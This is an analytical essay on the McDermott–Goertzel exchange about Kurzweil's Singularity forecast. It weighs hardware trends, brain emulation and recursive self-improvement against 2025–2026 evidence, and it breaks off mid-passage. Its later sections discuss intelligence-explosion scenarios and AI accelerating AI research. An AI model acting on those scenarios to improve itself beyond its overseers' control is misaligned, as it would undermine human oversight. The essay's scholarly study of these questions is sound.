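# McDermott and Goertzel on Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near (2006–2007)

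## Kurzweil's forecast and the two papers that disputed it

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, and that around 2045 technological change would become so fast that it would irreversibly transform human life. He calls the later period the Singularity. He bases both dates mostly on two trends. Computing was getting exponentially cheaper, and the resolution of brain scanning was improving at a similar rate. The AI researcher Drew McDermott disputed the argument in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2006. Ben Goertzel, also an AI researcher, replied in the same journal in 2007 that McDermott's objections failed, though Goertzel had his own reservations about Kurzweil's confidence and about how Kurzweil expected AI to be developed.

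### The three authors

Kurzweil came to forecasting through business. As a student in 1968 he wrote a program that matched high-school students to colleges. He ran it on the most powerful computer in New England at the time, which had one megabyte of memory and rented for a thousand dollars an hour. In 1974 he founded a company that developed the first software able to read print in any ordinary typeface. Kurzweil writes that most inventions fail because of bad timing rather than because engineers can't get them to work. So he began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, and by the 1980s the models interested him in their own right. *The Singularity Is Near* was his third book on the future of machine intelligence. It had sold 255,000 copies by 2020, according to an anniversary page on his own site (Kurzweil 2020, *celebrating*). In July 2006 he presented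 its argument in a talk to the Fellows of AAAI, an American association of AI researchers. Chao and Aggarwal took notes on the talk (2006, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*).

McDermott (1949–2022) worked on planning, the branch of AI in which a program finds a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. He took his degrees at MIT and joined the Yale faculty in 1976, according to his obituary, Beecher & Bennett's *Drew V. McDermott*. He had complained about his own field for decades. In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", he made fun of colleagues who named a piece of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then talked as though it understood something. But he had no objection in principle to a thinking computer. In his book *Mind and Mechanism* he defended computationalism, the thesis that a creature has a computational state, definable apart from its physical material, and that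 this state fixes its mental state. He disagreed with Kurzweil about whether the trends give good reason to expect a thinking computer.

Goertzel ran a small company, Novamente, that was trying to build the kind of AI Kurzweil and McDermott were arguing about. He promoted the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that solves problems in many domains and carries knowledge between them, whether or not it resembles a human mind. He contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task and cannot carry what it learns to another. Kurzweil's own term is "strong AI", by which he means human-level AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks. Proulx (2007), summarizing Goertzel's paper, explains that Goertzel avoids "strong AI" because the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase in a different sense.

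Both papers are short. *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006) is seven pages long (pages 1227 to 1233 of the journal's volume 170), and *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (Goertzel, 2007) is thirteen (pages 1161 to 1173 of volume 171). McDermott wrote about human-level AI again in 2007.

### The argument, premise by premise

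Kurzweil's own list of principles has more than thirty entries and takes in medical nanorobots, virtual reality and the eventual spread of intelligence through the universe. The part that leads to the two dates is much smaller:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, doubling about every year.
2. This growth will bring computers up to the capacity of the human brain, first in supercomputers (by about 2010) and then in personal computers (by about 2020).
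3. Brain scanning, whose resolution also doubles every year, will supply the brain's design, and researchers will have turned it into effective software by the mid-2020s.
4. With the hardware and the software both in hand, human-level AI arrives by 2029.
5. Such AI can read and change its own design, so it improves itself, and each round of improvement goes faster than the last.
6. The Singularity therefore arrives by about 2045.

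Kurzweil bases the first premise on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially. He treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one part of a longer trend. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors came before chips, and each took over when its predecessor could not be improved much further. He expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace chips in the same way. He also holds that the rate of growth itself rises, because a technology that gets cheaper attracts more research funding.

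Kurzweil's forecast relies on brain scanning to supply the software. In 2005 he counted models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions and expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades. He thought this manageable partly because of the genome's size. As Chao and Aggarwal recorded in 2006, he puts its compressed content at 30 to 100 million bytes and infers that the brain's initial design, which the genome has to specify, can't be hopelessly complicated. Most of the brain's later complexity comes from interacting with the world.

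Goertzel describes Kurzweil's route as human-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a scanned human brain on a computer. The label is fair but slightly loose, because Kurzweil mostly has in mind a less demanding method, in which researchers work out what each brain region does and write software that does the same job without imitating every cell. In the 2006 talk, he named ordinary AI research as a source of ideas in addition to brain scanning.

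Kurzweil uses the Turing test to judge whether a machine has reached human-level intelligence. In the test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In his view, passing indicates intelligence indistinguishable from a human's.

Premise 5 involves recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one in turn. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion" that would begin once a machine could out-design its designers. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the runaway change such machines would bring. Kurzweil uses the term more broadly. He defines the Singularity by the pace of change and its effect on human life, and he expects people to merge with the machines, so he considers the resulting civilisation still human.

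### Putting a number on the brain

To predict when computers will reach the brain's capacity, Kurzweil estimates that capacity in calculations per second. He takes a small brain region whose work has been reproduced in software, notes how much computing the software uses, and scales up to the whole brain. One of his estimates comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's work on the retina, another from the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts's model of hearing, and a third from a University of Texas group's simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain.

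| Region | Calculations per second | How Kurzweil scales up | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina | 10⁹ | The brain weighs 75,000 times as much | about 10¹⁴ |
| Locating sounds | 10¹¹ | The region holds at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | about 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10⁸ | The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons | about 10¹⁵ |

He then raises the figure to 10¹⁶ to be safe. That summer, in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he gave the same figure as "10 quadrillion calculations a second" and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He allows 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind, because the software would have to follow individual neurons and their connections.

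Kurzweil thinks the estimates support one another because they are so close, but they share an assumption. Each scales up from a region that handles sight, sound or movement, on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation per gram or per neuron. None starts from a region that does planning or language, presumably because nobody had working software for one. If those regions need more computation, all three figures are too low.

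Kurzweil replies that an error in the estimate would hardly matter. He calculates that if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a million times too low, about fifteen years later.

### How the doublings work

A simplified calculation, illustrative and not Kurzweil's own, makes it clear why he can be so relaxed. Suppose $1,000 buys 10⁹ operations a second in 2005 and a brain needs 10¹⁶. The gap is a factor of ten million, and the number of doublings that closes it is

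log₂(10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁹) = log₂(10⁷) ≈ 23.

At one doubling a year, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2028. At one doubling every eighteen months, that takes about 35 years, until 2040. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousand times too low, reaching it takes about ten more doublings, which moves the first date to 2038 and the second to 2055.

A thousandfold underestimate of the brain's computing capacity therefore delays the forecast by about a decade, and adding six months to the doubling time delays it by twelve years. Kurzweil puts the first delay at eight years instead of ten because he expects the doublings to speed up. With that acceleration, his chart reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. He gets from there to "around 2020" by adding special-purpose chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet.

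The calculation gives only a date for owning a machine with enough raw capacity, and that machine would also need suitable software. Kurzweil knows this. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, quotes him as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He allows the years between 2020 and 2029 for developing the software, relying on the scanning premise. AI Impacts objects that he shows at most that understanding of the brain grows fast in some sense. He does not measure its growth in years or compare it with the growth of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

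Kurzweil bases his 2045 date for the Singularity on a second hardware calculation. He estimates that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. At that rate, each year's new machines will total 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each). By the mid-2040s, he projects, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

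AI Impacts finds no clear reason why exceeding human intelligence a billionfold should count as a profound disruption when matching the whole of humanity in the early 2030s does not. Kurzweil also forecasts strikingly fast growth, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about fifteen years. That is thirty doublings, or one every six months. At the yearly doubling he reports for 2005, the same level would arrive in the early 2060s.

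Kurzweil uses self-improvement to answer the objection that human engineers could not keep up with change at that speed, and does not include it as a quantity in this calculation. He agrees that unaided people could not keep up, but replies that machines redesigning themselves would continue the trend. A reader could therefore accept every hardware figure up to 2029 and still reject his forecast for 2045 because they think the machines would not take over the work of improvement as he describes.

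### Where each critic parts company with him

McDermott shares the computational view of mind on which the forecast depends. His complaint is not about chips, and none of the three objections that Proulx lists from Goertzel's paper concerns the growth of computing power. McDermott disputes premise 3 because he thinks that scanning a brain into a computer would still leave us without an understanding of human intelligence. He also disputes premise 5. He considers it unrealistic that machines could augment their capacities without limit, and he finds circular reasoning in the case for what he calls superstrong AI, meaning AI far beyond the human level. More generally, he argues that Kurzweil has given no proof that a Singularity is coming.

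Goertzel grants Kurzweil much more. He thinks the extrapolations are roughly right and accepts brain emulation followed by self-improvement as one plausible future, but he disputes the certainty. Proulx reports that Goertzel would have liked confidence intervals on the dates. Goertzel prefers to think in scenarios, and those in his paper range from steady incremental progress and dead ends to several kinds of Singularity, including Kurzweil's. He also denies that human-level AI has to wait for premise 3. He proposes that an AI quite unlike a human being, living in an online virtual world and learning language from the people there, might reach human level before anyone has emulated a brain.

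## Whether trends in hardware and brain scanning lead to human-level AI

This account of McDermott's review relies on the passages Goertzel quotes in his reply. Besides the lack of proof, McDermott objects that better scans will help only if researchers also come to understand the computations that neurons perform. He also argues that even a copy of a person that nobody could tell from the original would not confirm AI, because it would leave open whether having a mind is a matter of computation.

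### Proof and probability

Goertzel answers that nobody can prove a claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so a forecaster can only argue that something is likely. That seems right, and McDermott presumably wasn't asking for a formal proof.

Proof does make sense for the related question of whether cognition is computable. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a debate book, treats AI as the study of how much of cognition, if any, is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance. This gives Kurzweil only limited support, because even if cognition is computable, the right program could still take five centuries to find.

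Goertzel's reply doesn't answer a milder version of McDermott's complaint, which is that Kurzweil's curves are evidence about the price of computing and the resolution of scanners, while his conclusion is about software. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader is 90% sure that computers will reach the brain's capacity in time and, given that, 40% sure that brain scanning will yield the software by 2029. The reader should then give Kurzweil's route a 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% chance of working by that date. Certainty about the hardware would raise that only to 40%, because almost all the doubt is about the software.

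Goertzel makes the related complaint that Kurzweil names years without confidence intervals, meaning a range of dates and the probability that the true date falls inside it. Goertzel wants them because people tend to be overconfident, as Proulx notes, and he prefers the attitude of Vinge, who stresses how little anyone can know about what is coming. Kurzweil's calculation that a thousandfold error would add only eight years covers only hardware, and doubling times can't be used to predict how long a missing idea will take. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had already made that point when he and Forrest Sawyer answered Kurzweil in *The Reality Club* (2002). McCarthy agreed that human-level AI would come, but he thought it needed fundamental conceptual advances. He wrote that it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500.

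Goertzel's own dates for human-level AI run from 2010, which he thought barely possible, to beyond 2100. He guessed that the route through neuroscience would get there around 2040. The manuscript of his paper once gives 2045 as Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but that is Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. His date for human-level AI is 2029.

### What a scan leaves out

McDermott's point about understanding follows from his view of neurons. He writes in *Mind and Mechanism* (quoted in O'Brien's 2003 *Virtually Philosophy*) that the content of the information a neuron encodes is what matters, and that the chemicals and voltages are only the medium. A scanner records the medium, so someone still has to work out what the cells are computing.

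The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test case. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) cite computer models that reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, but they still describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved challenge. Part of the trouble is that an electron microscope shows which neurons connect but captures very little about the transmitters, receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly one cell affects the next.

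Against this objection, Goertzel argues that a digital brain would be the best instrument neuroscience has ever had, because researchers could observe and alter it freely. They could stop it, read the state of every simulated neuron, cut one connection, restart it from the same moment and compare the two runs, which nobody can do with a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method yet records every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. So understanding might quickly follow emulation.

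The reply works only if someone can get the digital brain running, which also takes some understanding. I think McDermott and Goertzel's real disagreement is about how much it takes, and it helps to distinguish two kinds of understanding.

Building an emulation requires knowing what individual neurons and synapses do, in enough detail to imitate them, but it does not require a theory of how billions of them enable someone to plan a holiday or follow a proof. So McDermott is right that scans are useless without knowledge of how neurons and synapses behave, and Goertzel is right that a working copy could come before the broader theory.

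Neuroscientists disagree about what counts as understanding a neural circuit. Yuste (2015) suggests that a successful model should predict an animal's behaviour or mental state, or at least the future activity of its brain. He contrasts this with the stricter view of his mentor David Tank, who held that people who understand a circuit should be able to build it. An emulated brain would pass both tests, but its builders might have copied the wiring without knowing what any of it was for, and so produced intelligence without being able to explain it.

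### Whether a perfect copy would confirm AI

Computationalism is the view that a creature has a computational state, whatever it is made of, and that this state determines its mental state. The argument about copies depends on both claims. McDermott believes both, but he argues that a perfect copy would be poor evidence for either.

He is clearly right about a physical duplicate. If a machine rebuilt a person atom by atom, the duplicate would talk and reason like the original even if computationalism were false and thought depended on some special property of living tissue, because the machine would have copied the tissue too.

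Kurzweil instead proposes a program running on silicon. If that program reasoned like the original person, then reasoning would not require the special property of living tissue. That would be evidence for the first clause, though its strength would depend on how the program works. Meteorologists simulate storms, and nobody concludes that a storm is computing anything. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a brain might likewise show only that computers can calculate physics. A program that left out most of the chemistry and still reasoned like the person would be much better evidence, because it would identify a level of description at which computation alone is enough to produce the reasoning.

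Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that it had none.

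The second clause is harder to test, because a sceptic could deny that a digital person felt anything even if it behaved correctly. But Kurzweil's 2029 forecast concerns what machines can do, and a digital copy that could do a person's intellectual work would be human-level AI whether or not it felt anything. Goertzel accordingly treats emulation as an "existence proof" that at least one route to human-level AI is open. McDermott's objection has little force against Kurzweil's digital version, though it does show that a successful copy would settle less about the nature of mind than its builders might hope.

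### From half a mouse brain to whole flies

Goertzel cites a 2007 simulation of "half a mouse brain" as a sign that the route was more than a thought experiment. Researchers at IBM and the University of Nevada had run eight million simulated neurons, each with about 6,300 connections, on a supercomputer with 4,096 processors. One second of model time took ten seconds to compute. The neurons were simplified, and the researchers had generated the wiring largely at random instead of copying it from a mouse. The label "half a mouse brain" also overstates the size, since a whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The experiment was good evidence that computers could hold and update a network of that size, but not that anyone knew how to make the network work like a brain.

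Hardware has since advanced much more than knowledge of the brain's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations that approach the scale of the human brain, run on large clusters of graphics chips and again using simplified neurons. Memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing speed does. The models are also severely short of data. Researchers rarely have measurements of both the wiring and the activity of the same individual brain, and they don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

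The best work so far is on small animals. Several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain now exist, and whole-brain fly models reproduce the known behaviour of some circuits. In mammals, researchers work with fragments. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, a fraction of one per cent of the mouse's brain. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The consortium had first recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in the same tissue, which makes this one of the few datasets that link structure to function.

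Kurzweil expected scanning resolution to double every year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data bandwidth of neural recording, which depends on both the number of neurons recorded and how often the instruments sample them, grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. That is about one doubling every two and a half years. Doubling every year would have increased it by a factor of about 130,000. The comparison is rough because bandwidth and resolution are different quantities, but the gap is very large.

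Mapping has also become much cheaper, though over a longer period. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, partly because AI now traces the cells. Goertzel had allowed that some other kind of AI might arrive first and then help to map the brain. Even at $100 a neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to check. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Kurzweil's premise that brain research would supply the software for human-level AI by the mid-2020s was wrong.

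### Hardware against ideas

Kurzweil's hardware dates were more accurate, though too early. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 and performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit calculations per second. So $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³ calculations per second, two hundred times less than the 10¹⁶ his chart shows for that year. With the very low-precision four-bit arithmetic that AI programs can often use, the shortfall is closer to a factor of six.

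The shortfall mattered little, because AI companies don't train their models on thousand-dollar computers. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A brain running at Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations per second would take about 300 years, or roughly four lifetimes, to perform 10²⁶. His estimate of the brain's speed could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so the similarity between training and lifetime computation may be partly a coincidence. Still, the most capable AI systems appeared once developers could afford computation on about the scale he thought relevant.

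But more computation explains only part of the progress. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capability, while computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had measured the effect from outside the companies. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests by giving each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and fitting the formula

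score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α describes how sharply scores on a particular test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With all the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year. That is equivalent to 2.6 hardware doublings a year, compared with the one that Kurzweil counted on.

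OpenAI's figures suggest something similar. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Pretraining has since started to improve again.

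None of this makes hardware unimportant, because researchers need it to find the better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In this model, doubling computing power alone speeds up progress by about 37%. Many improvements also help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves almost nothing at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Cheap computing thus helped to produce the ideas as well as to run them, which is a better argument for Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware than the one he gave.

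### Training without a theory

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki writes that AI developers design rather little from scratch and mostly harness the results of a "simpler and less interpretable process", training a program to predict a very large body of data. This process, rather than Kurzweil's route or a theory of intelligence, produced the current systems. Artificial neural networks borrow a loose idea from the brain, but that idea dates from the 1940s and did not come from brain scanning.

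This is awkward for Kurzweil because he relied on brain scanning to explain where the software would come from. A Cato Institute review of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), attributes the success of the connectionist approach, in which networks of simple units learn from examples, to cheap computing power and plentiful training data. On that account, better hardware contributed more than brain scanning.

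McDermott's objection holds up better on explaining intelligence than on producing it. People can now build very capable systems without knowing how they work. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. McDermott expected this gap between having an intelligent system and understanding intelligence. But if his objection meant that engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it, there is now strong evidence against it, because developers had to understand the training process but could leave most of the rest to it.

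### The 2029 date

Kurzweil has not moved his dates. In a passage of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quoted by the Morning Star, he tells readers that the first superhuman AI is probably closer in time to them than his 2012 book is, and that babies born now will be finishing college when the Singularity happens. His forecasting record is hard to use as evidence either way. He rates his past predictions as 86% accurate, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), but some independent estimates are much lower.

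Trends in AI capability are better evidence. Ho and colleagues convert their scale into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the longest tasks it can complete at a given success rate. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a horizon of about 17 weeks of human work, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Goertzel had asked Kurzweil for this kind of interval, though this one assumes that the trend continues and covers only the sort of tasks that researchers have used to measure horizons. The forecast may already be too low, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of capability.

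As of December 2026, human-level AI by 2029 is a reasonable forecast, at least for intellectual work that people do at a computer. If it comes true, Kurzweil will have named the right year but been wrong about where the software would come from. How much credit he would deserve depends on how one reads his argument. The detailed version, that scanners will reveal the brain's methods and programmers will copy them, has failed. A cruder version, that researchers with enough cheap computing will find the software somehow, has held up well, and McDermott's objections about scans and copies don't apply to it.

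## Whether human-level AI would go on to improve itself

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045. The first would lead to the second only if machines took over the work of improving AI and kept getting better at it. McDermott objects that Kurzweil's argument for this is circular, and that improvement "without limit" presupposes general principles of intelligence, which may not exist.

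### Who does the clever work

Kurzweil relies on recursive self-improvement to carry AI past the human level. McDermott objects that only a machine already past that level could do the clever design work this requires, which would make the argument circular.

Goertzel answers by breaking the process into stages:

1. Researchers scan a human brain and run the scan as an emulation.
2. They experiment on the emulation until they understand how it produces intelligence.
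3. They use that understanding to build a human-level AGI whose design is easier to change than a brain's.
4. That AGI modifies itself and passes the human level.

People do the work in the first three stages, and the machine that begins the fourth is no cleverer than they are. Goertzel describes the fourth stage as a chain of minds. M1, at the human level, designs a slightly more intelligent M2, and M2 designs M3. No mind has to do a job that is too hard for it, because each only has to know how to build the next. M1 doesn't have to know how to build M3 or understand how M3 works.

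This shows that the argument is not logically circular, but whether a human-level mind can build something better than itself is still a question of fact. If people built M1, that would show only that human-level minds can design their equals. M2 also has to be better than M1 at designing minds. If it were better at chess and chemistry but not at AI research, the chain would stop.

Goertzel's model for such a process is the scientific community. Physicists in 1700 could not have designed a particle accelerator, but their successors eventually did, with each generation using the instruments and mathematics left by the last. None of them needed a better brain than Newton's. The analogy supports the claim that ordinary minds can achieve together what none could achieve alone. It is weaker support for an intelligence explosion, because some of the progress came from the enormous growth in the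 number of scientists over those centuries.

### Wings and the phrase "without limit"

Kurzweil expects engineers to amplify the principles of the brain, as they did with Bernoulli's principle. That principle relates the speed of a moving fluid to its pressure and helps explain why a wing lifts, and engineers created aviation by amplifying this subtle effect. McDermott doubts that intelligence has principles of this kind. If it is a large collection of special tricks that evolution accumulated one at a time, a complete account of the brain would give engineers nothing general to amplify.

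Goertzel concedes that improvement "without limit" is speculative. This does little to weaken Kurzweil's case, since an AI a hundred times better at research than the best people would transform human life even if improvement stopped there.

The comparison with the wing is also less helpful than either side suggests. Passenger jets fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s, although Bernoulli's principle still holds, so a general principle doesn't guarantee continued improvement. Large gains are also possible without one, because AI developers have made most of theirs by training programs whose workings they don't understand.

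### Ten generations of minds

A little arithmetic shows how much the chain by itself establishes. Set the ability of the first mind at 1, and let gₙ be the fractional gain that the nth generation makes over the one before. After n generations ability stands at

(1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ).

Everything depends on what happens to the gains. The figures below are invented, and all three chains start with a gain of 10%.

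| Gain in each generation | Ability after 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | Passes 100 in the 49th generation |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 1.33 | No ceiling, but doubling takes about 620 generations |
| 10%, then half the previous gain each time | 1.21 | Never passes about 1.21 |

In the last chain, every mind builds a better one, forever, but none is more than about a fifth more able than the first. Goertzel's chain can therefore exist without an explosion. To argue that it would lead to one, he would need a reason to think that the gains stay large.

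Kurzweil's claim is about pace, so the time each generation takes to build also matters. If each takes a month, ten generations take ten months. If the first takes a month and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements were made first, ten generations take 1,023 months, or about 85 years, even though each still delivers its full 10% improvement.

### McDermott and Chalmers

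McDermott made the point about shrinking gains himself in 2012, in a dispute with the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued in 2010 that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI above the human level (AI+), and that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. McDermott replied that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit.

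In *The Singularity*, his reply to this and 25 other commentaries, Chalmers points out that his definitions already rule out such a series, because they require each AI to exceed its predecessor by at least some fixed amount δ. After n generations the total gain is at least nδ, which eventually passes any ceiling. That is correct, but a sceptic can instead deny that each AI will manage to build a successor δ better than itself.

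Chalmers accepts this. He says the key issue is what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He believes it mainly because he thinks small differences in a designer's ability tend to produce much larger differences in the designs. He admits he has no conclusive argument for the thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined it.

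A teacher in one of his audiences offered a parody that shows why the argument needs examining. Suppose someone trains a "superteacher" who is better than every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupils' brains limits their improvement anyway. AI design may be different because a designer can also change the machine's capacity, but the form of the argument doesn't establish this difference.

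McDermott's other argument in 2012 used a famous unsolved problem in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a computer can easily check an exam timetable for clashes, but finding a clash-free timetable that fits into a given number of slots may take a very long search. Timetabling is "NP-complete", which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. If P≠NP, no fast method for timetabling exists.

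Chalmers had relied on "extendible methods", ways of building AI that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott read the phrase in a strict mathematical sense, requiring each improvement to produce a program that could quickly solve all the solvable problems of some NP-complete kind, up to a size that grew with every improvement. No method can meet this requirement if P≠NP.

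Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of a research group then called the Singularity Institute, replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require this. They agreed that P≠NP is probably true, but argued that a program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve every timetabling problem quickly either. An AI could produce far better timetables than any school administrator and still fail on the worst cases. Muehlhauser reported that he sent the rebuttal to McDermott, who said he agreed with it. Muehlhauser added that the rebuttal didn't cover everything he disputed in McDermott's paper.

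Chalmers replied separately that he used extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to AI+, and that a small, finite amount of extension is enough for that. Beyond AI+, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods.

By this stage McDermott had narrowed his doubts considerably. According to Chalmers, he allowed that AI+ was possible, and said it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible, but he still saw little reason to believe in AI++.

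### Many copies, running fast

Goertzel has another way to avoid the circularity that doesn't need M2. Once one human-level AI researcher exists as software, anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies cheaply. No copy would be cleverer than a person, but together they could do more research than any group of people.

Chalmers similarly argues against McDermott that even if human intelligence were close to the best any algorithm can achieve, greater speed and larger numbers might produce something very close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so this being would have to think about 160 million times faster than a person and do the work of hundreds.

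The Manhattan Project spent much of its five years building reactors and separating uranium, and faster thinking would not have made the uranium separate any sooner. AI researchers also have to wait for training runs on a limited supply of chips. In the model that Tadepalli uses, multiplying research labour by a thousand while the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed speeds up progress by a factor of 1000^0.55, or about 45. That would still be an extraordinary change, if the formula holds so far outside ordinary experience. But the copies also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

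Copies of one mind may also share its weaknesses. *rTaste* (2026) describes a test in which a model read a recent research paper and proposed five inexpensive experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team of agents. The team's proposals were not measurably better on average. More agents can run more experiments, but this result gives no reason to expect them to choose better ones.

So copies do avoid the circularity McDermott described. The size of the effect depends on how much of AI research is thinking and how much is waiting for results. Neither he nor Goertzel could measure that in 2007.

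### AI at work on AI

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

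The factor of two is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3, and Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Still, the result surprised well-informed people such as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who Mowshowitz reports had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

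This is strong evidence against the circularity objection. AI is already helping to improve AI while people still direct the work. According to *rTaste*, an earlier METR assessment of four leading AI companies found no sign that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. A machine evidently doesn't have to exceed human level to contribute to the next machine. McDermott could fairly answer that people still supply some of the cleverness in Anthropic's loop, so it is not yet a chain of minds.

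Doubling the pace of progress also takes more than it seems to. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. (She is at METR but did not take part in the study.)

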